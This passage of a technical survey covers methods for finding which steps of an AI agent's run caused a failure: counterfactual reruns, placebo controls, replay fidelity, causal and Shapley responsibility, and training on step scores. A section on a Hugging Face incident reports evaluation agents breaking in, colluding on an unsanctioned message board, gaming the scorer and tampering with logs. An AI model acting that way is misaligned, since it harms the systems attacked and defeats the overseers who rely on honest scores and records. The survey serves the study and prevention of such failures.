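The definitions apply easily to safety, since they only need a test of whether a run failed, and a data leak can count as the failure. The accuracy figures apply less well. An agent can leak data and still complete its task, so the final answer may give a reader no reason to look for a mistake. But an email to an outsider is a specific event in the log, which makes it easier to find than a task the agent dropped without saying so.

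The idea of a correction is the hardest part of the definition to transfer to unsafe outcomes. To fix a wrong answer, an agent has to find the right one, but it can avert most harms by doing nothing. If refusing the task counted as a correction, the first step of almost every unsafe run would be decisive. The definition therefore has to be limited to actions that were mistakes, and whether an action was a mistake depends on what the agent was allowed to do. If the company permits opening raw records for feedback requests, the office agent's first mistake comes later, just as StepSafe's landmarks moved when the annotators applied different rules.

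People can agree on where unsafe behaviour starts, at least in runs built for the purpose. *AgentDrift* describes StepShield, a set of 9,429 runs by coding agents, some of which steal data or take permissions they shouldn't have. Its annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

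The transcripts let investigators follow how the agents worked together. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Investigators could not have learned this from the final scores.

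Blaming a single agent and step would be much harder. About 700 agents joined the attack, so correcting one of them would probably not have stopped the rest. An earlier step, such as the first use of the message board, might pass Who&When's test, but other agents could have found it later.

The record was also incomplete and partly open to manipulation. METR noted gaps in the data in an earlier draft, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August. The agents had tried to tamper with logs, so investigators of such a run need to compare the transcript with records the agents couldn't change.

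OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had called on companies to look further back, at what motives drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A week of transcripts can show what the agents were trying to do, but tracing that aim to a decision made in training would take training records and experiments on the models.

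## Rerunning from an earlier step to test the suspicion

An investigator who suspects a particular step can test the suspicion with a counterfactual rerun. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, does this in five steps:

1. Restore everything to the state just before the suspected step.
2. Carry out a replacement action there.
3. Let the same agent continue by itself, several times.
4. Restore the state again, carry out the agent's original action, and let the agent continue equally often. These reruns are the *placebo*.
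5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate after the replacement.

The placebo is necessary because an agent that chooses partly at random may act safely on a second try whatever the investigator changed. Suppose the office agent formats the raw records before copying them, and an investigator wrongly blames the formatting. With a different format, 70 percent of the reruns end safely, but so do 70 percent of the placebo reruns, so the gain is zero. Without the placebo, the investigator could mistake the new format for a repair.

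The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for the three corrections that would have prevented the leak.

| Correction | Safe after the correction | Safe after the original action | Gain | Gain if the agent always repeats its choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate data instead of raw records | 100% | 70% | 30 | 100 |
| Redacting instead of copying | 100% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Internal list instead of external address | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

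In the last column, an agent that has opened the raw records always copies them and picks the external address, so the placebo always leaks. The transcript and the corrections are the same, but the first correction now gains 100 points instead of 30. The score therefore depends on how the agent would have continued and may not hold for another agent or a later version of this one.

*ReplayRCA* uses five continuations for each action, which gives only a rough estimate for a single run. After the office agent opens the raw records, there is a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) that all five placebo runs end safely. In that case, the investigator would conclude that opening the records made no difference.

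Methods without a placebo can wrongly identify harmless steps as the cause of a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as a cause if any of several proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. With three proposals, harmless formatting changes would pass this test 97 percent of the time. *VERSE* (2026), which repairs coding agents' runs, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. This test is stricter, but a harmless change would still pass 49 percent of the time.

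*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much luck contributes to repairs. When 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems were restarted from the beginning, with up to three attempts each, 6.9 percent succeeded. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three repeats. In one successful restart, the system gave the accepted answer, 30 percent, to a question about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but acknowledged that it had relied on general patterns because it lacked the data.

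Luan and colleagues also tried restarting at a step that looked suspicious, with an instruction suited to the symptom. A single attempt repaired 20 percent of the failures, compared with 3.7 percent when they restarted at a random step. The random restarts included no such instruction, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step.

### How well models find a repair

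*ReplayRCA* uses failures by small models that do office work for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. The failed runs average 66 steps. To rule out bad luck, the researchers kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts. They also replayed the agent's own first irreversible action and dropped the run if more than 20 percent of the continuations succeeded. This left 62 systematic failures. The office agent leaks data in only 15 percent of its runs, so its leak would probably be excluded, as would many other rare safety failures.

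Thirteen models each read the failed runs and named one step and one replacement action per run. Grok 4.7 had the highest average gain, 51.3 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3 points, but gained 47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, so the results don't establish a ranking. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

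The placebo made a large difference to these scores. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step and kept the original action, 27.7 percent of the continuations still succeeded.

A plausible correction can also make the outcome worse. In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine models corrected the email, and with each correction the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five continuations, while three of the five placebo runs succeeded, so this correction scored −60.

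Always naming the last step does poorly here, though it scores well on some transcript-reading benchmarks. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

*ReplayRCA* also tests whether models can prevent the failures they can explain. A supervisor model follows the run, sees each irreversible action before it takes effect, and may replace one of them. It isn't told whether the run will fail, and the researchers mix in 25 runs that succeeded. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points in hindsight but only 30.6 as a supervisor. Its interventions came early, and most made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

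Three other models tested in both roles showed no reliable difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, the gap means that a developer shouldn't choose a supervisor by its hindsight score alone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, was one of the two best supervisors.

The benchmark accepts any repair that works, even if the failure began at a different step. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a model gets credit for either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund. In the office agent's run, correcting the address gains the most, although the agent's first mistake was opening the raw records. An investigator looking for the earliest cause would need a different rule, such as choosing the earliest step whose correction gains clearly more than zero.

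### When a rerun identifies a cause

In the survey of credit assignment discussed at the start, Zhang states the conditions under which a rerun measures the effect of an action. In simplified form, the effect is

Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′) | z, ρ]

R(a) is the final score after the original action a, and R(a′) is the score after the alternative. The state before the action is z, and ρ stands for everything that the experimenter has to specify about what follows: the agent's policy, the length of the run, the scoring and the source of randomness. The average difference between the two sets of reruns is an unbiased estimate of Δ if three conditions hold:

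- The experimenter restores the same z before each action.
- Both actions are possible in that state and have a consistent meaning.
- All the reruns follow the same ρ.

Under these conditions, the action is the only systematic difference between the two sets. The sets may use the same random numbers or separate ones, which can change how noisy the estimate is but not what it measures.

The restored state has to include facts that nobody recorded, such as the hidden coin in the opening example. The logs couldn't show whether choosing A raises or lowers the success rate, but a rerun can. The experimenter restores a run in which the coin showed tails, so that the agent did B, and forces the agent to do A instead. The rerun succeeds if A is the better action and fails if it is the worse one. The experimenter doesn't need to know that there is a coin, as long as the restored state includes it.

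If the experimenter restored only the text and the coin were flipped again, many reruns of each action would still show the average effect of A, but not what A would have done in that particular run.

When rerunning is impossible, logs support a causal claim only under two assumptions. The first is that, given the recorded state, nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. The coin violates this assumption. The second is that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions in that state.

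### Saved states that do not match the run

Restoring a saved state exactly does not guarantee that the rerun will match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, byte for byte, but the continuation departed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20 percent failed.

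A computer usually takes its "random" numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, called the seed. The snapshots didn't record how much of this sequence the live run had already used, so the restored copies read it from a different position. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run. States they rebuilt by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning also matched.

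Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from the live run. A developer who only compared reruns with each other would have missed the error. The agreement can also make results look more certain than they are. If tool failures were the only source of randomness, five such copies would amount to a single trial.

The mismatch never changed the final grade, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether the mismatch would affect a language model's behaviour. An investigator estimating an average effect doesn't need to reproduce the original random numbers, as long as new ones come from the same distribution, but exact replay matters for claims about what would have happened in one particular run.

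A less excusable restoration error occurred in a second environment, where the program kept using a copy of its database in memory and ignored the restored files without reporting an error. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes five bugs that replay checks and audits caught during a study of agent failures. Two of these bugs would have produced a false conclusion.

Language models also have an internal state. Many methods return a model to an earlier point by giving it the same text again. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared this with resuming from saved results of the model's earlier computation. The two differ slightly because rounding errors depend on how the computer groups its calculations.

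Matteson tested tokens at which a model was almost undecided between two options, in answers to school maths problems. The test recorded whether the estimated credit for each token was positive, negative or zero. Two identical reruns from the saved state disagreed on 9 to 23 percent of the estimates. Disagreement was 14 to 28 percentage points higher when the text was re-fed to the model instead. Most of these changes were to or from zero and showed no clear bias in either direction, so averages over many tokens are fairly reliable, more so than lists of the most important tokens. Software that keeps the order of calculations fixed eliminated the disagreement.

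People who use a model through a company's servers often can't choose the software that runs it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, they could compare four pairs of answers, and none matched. Running several continuations and a placebo is therefore useful even when the investigator has restored the environment perfectly.

### Choosing again instead of correcting

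A rerun can test a step without correcting it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before the suspected one and lets the same agent choose again from there. The step's effect is the difference between the failure rate in these reruns and 100 percent, the rate assigned to the original run because it failed.

| Choice the agent makes again | Runs that leak | Effect | Effect if the agent always repeats its choices |
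|---|---|---|---|
| Which file to open | 15% | 85 | 0 |
| Whether to copy or redact | 30% | 70 | 0 |
| Which address to use | 50% | 50 | 0 |

The ranking is the reverse of the one from corrections, because an agent that repeats an early choice also repeats all the later ones. For the same reason, even a harmless formatting step just before the copying would have an effect of 70. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is reliably above zero and calls it the *point of commitment*. In the office agent's run, this is the choice of address. The effects fall by 15, 20 and 50 points from one step to the next, ending at 0 for the queue, and these drops match the critic's shares of the blame.

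This rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If the agent picked the external address 95 percent of the time, rerunning that choice 20 times would produce about one safe ending. That is too few to rule out an effect of zero, so the method would probably attribute the unsafe outcome to the copying instead.

The last column of the table shows a more serious limitation. If the agent always makes the same mistake, letting it choose again changes nothing, so the method finds no cause. Causal Agent Replay is better suited to failures that happen by chance, while the corrections in *ReplayRCA* can also reveal mistakes the agent always makes. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay only on two artificial models with known causes. In one, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified it. The software also computes Shapley shares, which divide the blame when several mistakes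 cause a failure together.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a rerun to improve the diagnosis. A model identifies a suspected step and proposes a patch for it. The system reruns the agent with the patch, and if the outcome changes, the model uses the difference between the two runs to revise its diagnosis. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to examine the runs. The improvement was largest for structured tool use.

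According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT's patch is a message added to the recorded conversation. Adding a message at any of many steps can prevent the same failure. For example, an instruction not to send customer names outside the company would probably stop the leak whether the office agent received it before opening the records or just before picking an address. A successful patch would then show that the instruction works, but not which step was at fault.

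REFLECT addresses this with placebo messages and patches at the wrong step, but these controls ran with slightly more randomness than the main reruns, so the comparison isn't exact. *ReplayRCA* limits the problem by allowing only one action and removing most of the free text that could carry instructions. Neither Causal Agent Replay nor REFLECT reports measuring how well its restored states match the original run.

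### Whether an error could still be repaired

Reruns can also show whether a run was still recoverable after a mistake. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, studied errors that a small language model made on competition maths problems. A larger "teacher" model took over, continuing from the error in some reruns and undoing it and trying again in others, with the same remaining budget. They labelled each error based on the success rates.

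| Label | Success when continuing | Success after undoing the error | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | At least 50% | Any | 65 |
| Irreversible but avoidable | At most 25% | At least 50% | 34 |
| Ambiguous | Any other combination | Any other combination | 101 |

If a teacher that always chooses the safe option took over from the office agent, opening and copying the raw data would be recoverable errors, because the teacher could still pick the internal list. Choosing the external address would be irreversible but avoidable. These labels estimate the point of no return by experiment, without a formal model or a learned value. But the estimate depends on the teacher, and a less capable one could make an earlier error look irreversible.

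Half of the 200 states were ambiguous, often because the evidence favoured neither option strongly enough. Jiang and colleagues used the labels to decide which errors the small model should learn to correct and which it should undo. The resulting model solved 57.8 percent of a set of new problems, compared with 51.7 percent for the best alternative. Its training used about three times as many teacher tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the labels are worth the extra tokens.

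### When the act cannot be repeated

Rerunning the office agent with its real mail system would send customer data to outsiders again. An investigator can instead use a stand-in that records the address and sends nothing. Shah simulates tools this way and does not cover real tools with side effects. A stand-in is enough if the violation is complete once the agent acts. It is less reliable if the outcome depends on the recipient's reply, because someone has to invent that reply.

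Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, restarts the agents but gives them the recorded results of their model and tool calls from before the suspected step. New calls begin only at that step. This method reproduced the original failure in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent for complete reruns. The advantage was larger when more of the run came before the suspected step.

The outside world can still change between the original run and the rerun. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, a request to Wikipedia worked in the original run but was refused during the replay because there had been too many requests. The agent may also have changed the outside world during the original run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that renamed an account in a company's shared directory when it should only have searched the directory. Restoring the agent's state would not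 undo the renaming, so the rerun would start from a different situation.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also hard to replay, because the same clicks may lead to a different screen if a page loads more slowly. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retried such replays up to three times and excluded the cases where they still failed. This is reasonable for measuring recovery, but it leaves out the runs that are hardest to reproduce, which may have gone wrong for different reasons.

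Physical events usually can't be restored. A recording of a robot contains only what followed the original command, so it can't substitute for a rerun. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) warns against treating such a recording as evidence of what a changed command would have done.

When a failed run can't be repeated, a learned model of the world can partly fill the gap. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), the model uses the observed outcome to help predict what another command would have done under the same disturbance. Commands chosen this way succeeded in 35 to 69 percent of test events, compared with 14 to 23 percent for a planner that knew the simulator's exact rules but not the observed outcome. The outcome of a failed run can therefore be valuable evidence about the alternatives.

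Zhang recommends limiting each claim to the kind of evidence behind it:

| Available evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Reruns from a restored state | The effect of the action, given how the run continues |
| Logs that meet the two assumptions above | The effect of the action, if the assumptions are true |
| A model of the world | The effect of the action within that model |
| A critic or a judge | A prediction of the outcome |

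Where reruns are possible, the company can still use them to test weaker evidence. For example, it could rerun some of the office agent's tasks with a stand-in mail system and compare the results with its critic's predictions. If the results match the predictions, the company has some reason to trust the critic on similar runs that it can't repeat.

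## Dividing responsibility among several decisions or agents

A rerun that corrects one step can miss a real cause. If two office agents each email the same customer records to an outsider at the same moment, neither email passes the but-for test, because the other would still leak the records. Or suppose a single agent emails the records on Monday but would otherwise have sent them on Tuesday. Correcting Monday's choice only delays the leak by a day. To prevent the leak in the rerun, the investigator also has to block the Tuesday email, even though the agent didn't send it in the original run.

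### Causes that a single correction misses

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *actual causality* for such cases. It concerns what caused one particular event, not what tends to cause events of that kind. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use the current version, under which a set of one or more decisions caused a leak if it meets three conditions:

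1. The agents made these decisions, and the leak happened.
2. Different decisions would have prevented the leak, provided that certain other events stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The investigator chooses which events to hold fixed. The agent sent nothing on Tuesday, so the investigator can hold that fixed and remove Monday's email. The leak then doesn't happen, so Monday's email is a cause. Holding events fixed doesn't help with the two simultaneous emails, because each leaks the records by itself. Only changing both prevents the leak, so the pair is the cause and each email is part of it.

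Halpern and Pearl's original definition also let the investigator suppose that the other email was never sent, so each email counted as a cause by itself. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) makes the same comparison using a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started alone.

Woydt and colleagues also published the first algorithm that provably lists every actual cause of an event. It starts from the outcome that didn't happen, such as "no leak", and works backward through the model's equations to find the combinations of events that would have allowed it. In tests on random models, the algorithm was practical for up to 15 variables. A 64-step run has at least 64 actions, so an investigator would have to simplify it heavily before using the algorithm.

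### The size of the smallest change

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) turned this all-or-nothing notion of cause into a number, the *degree of responsibility*. A decision's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that decision.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter could reverse the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. Each of the office agent's three choices in the original example has a degree of 1, while each of the two simultaneous emails has a degree of 1/2. The degrees don't have to add up to 1.

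Engineers can use the degree of responsibility to measure redundancy. If any one of three components is enough to meet a requirement, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two.

But the degree of responsibility depends on how many things must change, not on how large each change is. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election where one person controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If the first person can split the 1,000 votes, the second has a degree of 1/2, because one change by the first person can make the single vote decisive.

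The degree of responsibility also depends on which imagined situations the investigator accepts. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we can imagine that Billy throws and misses. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, we have to imagine that he doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

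### Fixing the run except at a few states

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time in random order, a member's *Shapley value* is the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when that member joins.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, apply this to the states of a failed run. Their method uses a formal model that lists the possible transitions, and it has four steps:

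1. Choose a set of states, C.
2. At every state of the failed run outside C, allow only the transition that the run actually took.
3. Allow every available transition at the states in C, and check whether the right choices there could have guaranteed safety.
4. Repeat this for every possible set, and average how much each state adds.

The share of state s among n states is

share(s) = Σ_C [|C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C)]

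where the sum covers every set C that doesn't contain s, and v(C) is 1 if C could have secured safety and 0 otherwise.

In the original office example, controlling any one of s0, s1 or s2 is enough to prevent the leak. The first of these three states to join adds 1, and the states that join later add nothing. Each is equally likely to come first, so each gets one third. The agent has no choice at s3, so s3 gets nothing.

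### What happens off the recorded run

Changing a decision can lead to states that the failed run never visited, so the method needs an assumption about the choices made there. The *optimistic* version assumes they help prevent the harm, while the *pessimistic* version assumes they work toward it unless the state belongs to C.

The two versions agree on the original example because every alternative immediately ends safely. Now suppose that opening the aggregate file leads to a new state a, where the agent can still attach the raw records to its message. In the pessimistic version, controlling s0 alone no longer prevents the leak, because an agent that opens the aggregate file then attaches the records at a. Making that route safe requires control of both s0 and a.

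| State | Optimistic share | Pessimistic share | Degree by smallest change, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| s1 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1 |
| s2 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1/12 | 1/2 |

The pessimistic version assigns part of the responsibility for the leak to a state that the run never visited. This makes little sense as an account of this run, but a developer can learn from it that fixing s0 without fixing a would still allow a leak.

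Optimistic shares are easy to compute. When the goal is to avoid a failure state, the program finds every state that could have prevented the harm on its own and divides responsibility equally among them, which takes polynomial time. For pessimistic shares, deciding whether a state has any share is NP-complete and computing the share is #P-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every model. With 30 states, there are about a billion sets of states to check.

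### Finding one faulty centrifuge

In many large models, only a few states could have changed the outcome. Baier and colleagues find them with a *refinement algorithm*, which starts by treating all the states as one block. If control of a block can change the outcome, the algorithm splits the block and checks again. It stops when every block that can change the outcome contains only one state. They prove that the states in the remaining blocks have no share of the responsibility, so the program only has to compute shares for the states it singled out.

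The algorithm's speed depends on where it splits a block. The best choice is usually a state on the *frontier*. Such a state is safe only if the block cooperates, and it leads directly to a state whose safety doesn't depend on the block. When the algorithm chose frontier states, it finished within a minute on six of nine test models, including one with almost a million states that took less than two seconds. It finished on none of them when it split at random. Refinement doesn't help when every state matters.

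The paper's extended version, from 2026, applies the algorithm to a model of a medical laboratory with ten centrifuges and 1.7 million states. Each centrifuge measures how far a sample soaks into a test strip in three minutes. Infected samples soak in faster, so the centrifuge reports an infection if the sample travels at least 4 centimetres. A model checker found that the laboratory could report more clean samples than it had received.

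The researchers grouped the states into 53 components and shared actions. Checking every set of these would have meant about nine quadrillion cases, but the refinement algorithm took less than 30 seconds. It assigned half of the responsibility to Centrifuge 5, whose code used "≤" instead of "=" when checking whether three minutes had passed, so it could stop early and report an infected sample as clean. The scheduler, which decides which component acts next, received the other half because it could have kept samples away from Centrifuge 5, although its code contained no error.

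### The case against equal shares

Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it takes all combinations of changes into account, while the smallest-change rule considers only one. Under that rule, a state that matters in a single combination of size three gets a higher degree of responsibility than one that matters in hundreds of combinations of size four. In the example with the extra state a, the smallest-change rule rates s1 twice as high as s0, while the Shapley value rates it five times as high.

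The Shapley value has its own weakness, because the shares always add up to 1. When two decisions led to a leak, each gets a share of 1/2 whether correcting either one alone would have prevented the leak or both corrections were needed. The smallest-change rule gives each decision a degree of 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A developer who saw only the Shapley shares would not know whether correcting one decision was enough.

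The shares in the office example are also equal because the model lists what the agent could have done but not how likely each action was, which makes the three choices interchangeable. A critic that uses the probabilities assigns them 0.15, 0.2 and 0.5 of the leak. Equal shares are reasonable if all we know is that each choice could have prevented the harm, but they are not evidence that the choices were equally dangerous.

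Shares of responsibility become almost useless when the agent can stop at any step. If stopping at any one of 64 steps would have prevented the harm, each step gets 1/64 of the responsibility. Minsky doubted this kind of equal split in 1961.

The shares also depend on how finely the modeller divides the run. Suppose the modeller splits the choice of address into two states, one for the type of recipient and one for the name, and each has a safe alternative. Four states now share the responsibility, and the choice of address gets half of it instead of a third, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

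### Agents that see only part of the situation

When several agents contribute to a failure, it may be that none of them knows enough to prevent it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) addresses this with *strategic* responsibility. A group is strategically responsible if, at some point in the run, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm in every situation it couldn't tell apart from the real one. The group must also be as small as possible.

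Suppose an agent has to send a message to one of two mailing lists and cannot see which of them includes outsiders. If the message reaches outsiders, the agent isn't strategically responsible alone, because it had a safe option but couldn't identify it. The agent may be strategically responsible together with another agent that knows who is on the lists.

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study a standard model in which several agents act in the same environment and each sees only part of it. They argue that the usual definitions of cause do not account for how agents respond to one another.

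In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine, and an assassin who sees this poisons the other drink. If the antidote goes in the water, the current Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way. A company could make the same mistake by blaming a data leak on its choice of which of two mail routes to monitor, when the agent would have leaked the data through whichever route was unwatched.

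Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this. It starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set counts as a cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the altered run. The other actions in the set are *contingencies*, which also have to change but don't count as causes. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action isn't in the set and gets no responsibility.

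The definition also covers the agent with a backup plan. Monday's email is a cause, and Tuesday's choice is a contingency because the agent would have known on Tuesday that it hadn't yet sent the records.

### Lowering responsibility by planning to try again

Counting contingencies creates a problem for the smallest-change rule, because a backup plan then lowers an agent's degree of responsibility. An agent that sends the records on Monday with no backup plan gets a degree of 1, but one that would have tried again on Tuesday gets only 1/2, because preventing the leak takes two changes. A developer who penalised agents in proportion to their degree would give the more persistent agent the smaller penalty.

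Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own contingencies, so both agents get a degree of 1. They also average over many causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree.

The researchers compared the definitions on 250 games of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, played in teams of two. They looked for the actions that had kept one team from winning. With six cards per player, the team took 12 actions in a game. In at least half of the games, the current Halpern-Pearl definition counted two or more actions, and the but-for definition three or more, as parts of causes when the researchers would treat them as contingencies. Correcting this changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 percentage points in the most affected games, depending on the scoring method.

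The scoring method can also change who gets more of the responsibility. In one five-card game that ended in a draw, the researchers found 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies. As they included more of this information in the score, the larger share of the responsibility moved from one player to the other.

These experiments relied on exhaustive search, which quickly becomes impractical. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) replaced it with a search that spends more time on promising combinations of changes. On a ten-card version of the game Euchre, this search found the exact degrees of responsibility within about 420,000 simulated steps, while exhaustive search could take more than ten billion.

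That result assumes the investigator knows every random event behind the game, including how the opponents would have responded to different cards. When the researchers had to infer these events from the recorded game, more than three quarters of the results were within 0.25 of the correct degree. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computing time can't always reduce it, because the record may not contain enough information.

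### From states to components

A developer usually needs to know which component to repair rather than which individual states mattered. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2025) groups states into *actors* and computes a Shapley share of responsibility for each actor. An actor can be a software module, all the states in which a variable has a certain value, or a type of action. The amount of computation roughly doubles with each additional actor but grows only in proportion to the number of states, so a large model with few actors is manageable.

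Suppose one agent fetches the office files, a second drafts the message and a third picks the address. Each gets a third of the responsibility for the leak. If the company merges the fetching and drafting agents, the merged agent gets half, not two thirds. An investigator therefore can't find a component's share by adding up the shares of its states. Baier and colleagues give an example in which two states have shares of 1/2 and 1/4 separately, but a block containing both has a share of 0.

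Small modelling choices can have a large effect on how responsibility is divided. In a standard problem about philosophers who share forks at a table, the scheduler had all the responsibility in the original model, because its choice of the next action also determined which fork a philosopher took. In a revised model, each philosopher first chose a fork and then picked it up. The scheduler's share fell to one half, and the philosophers and forks shared the rest.

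Shares of responsibility can still help locate errors. In a model of a protocol that resends lost data, two thirds of the responsibility for a failed transmission went to the point where the sender waits for a reply. This surprised the researchers, because the sender makes no choice there. When they added the state of the communication channel to the analysis, the responsibility moved to the point where the channel starts to transmit and can lose data.

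### Why a large share is not a large fault

In another example from the same paper, Rebeca installs ordinary glass in a window instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada breaks it with a rock. Julia could also have thrown one. Rebeca gets two thirds of the responsibility, and Ada and Julia get one sixth each, because Rebeca could have kept the window from breaking on her own, while Ada and Julia would both have had to not throw a rock. Ada and Julia get equal shares even though Ada threw the rock and Julia did nothing, and Rebeca gets the largest share even though she may have had no reason to expect either of them to throw anything.

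The shares measure the power to prevent an outcome, but not whether anyone broke a rule, what each person intended or what downsides a safer choice would have had. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and possible alternative actions, though moral judgments seem to require both. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) note that causing a death doesn't automatically make a marksman blameworthy, since the shot may have been reasonable if the victim would otherwise have endangered other people.

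Chockler and Halpern take knowledge into account in a separate *degree of blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

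If the office agent sends out a file labelled "aggregate" and has no reason to suspect that it contains names, its degree of responsibility for the leak can be 1 while its degree of blame is 0. The degree of blame can be higher if we base it on what the agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the risk was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. The formula doesn't determine which standard of knowledge is right.

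## Training language-model agents with step-by-step judgments

A developer who knows which decisions led to a leak still has to change the agent's behaviour. For a language model, this usually means reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training makes its actions more or less likely depending on a score. The score can apply to the whole run or to each step.

### One score for a whole run

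GRPO, the method that S-trace modifies, scores whole runs. A run's score is the difference between its reward and its group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the office agent handles the same request eight times and leaks once, with a reward of 1 for a safe run and 0 for a leak. Every action in the leaking run then gets a score of −2.65, and every action in the seven safe runs gets +0.38.

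If the agent reads the request carefully in all eight runs, this does no harm, because one penalty of 2.65 and seven rewards of 0.38 cancel out. But if it checks the recipient's name only in the leaking run, that useful step gets the full penalty, and nothing in the group offsets it. Such errors average out over many runs, but leaks are rare and runs are expensive. With a leak rate of 15 percent, 27 percent of groups of eight contain no leak, so the agent learns nothing about leaking from them.

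GRPO also reinforces bad steps. Half of the runs in which the office agent copies raw data end safely because it happens to pick the internal list, and training on those runs makes copying more likely.

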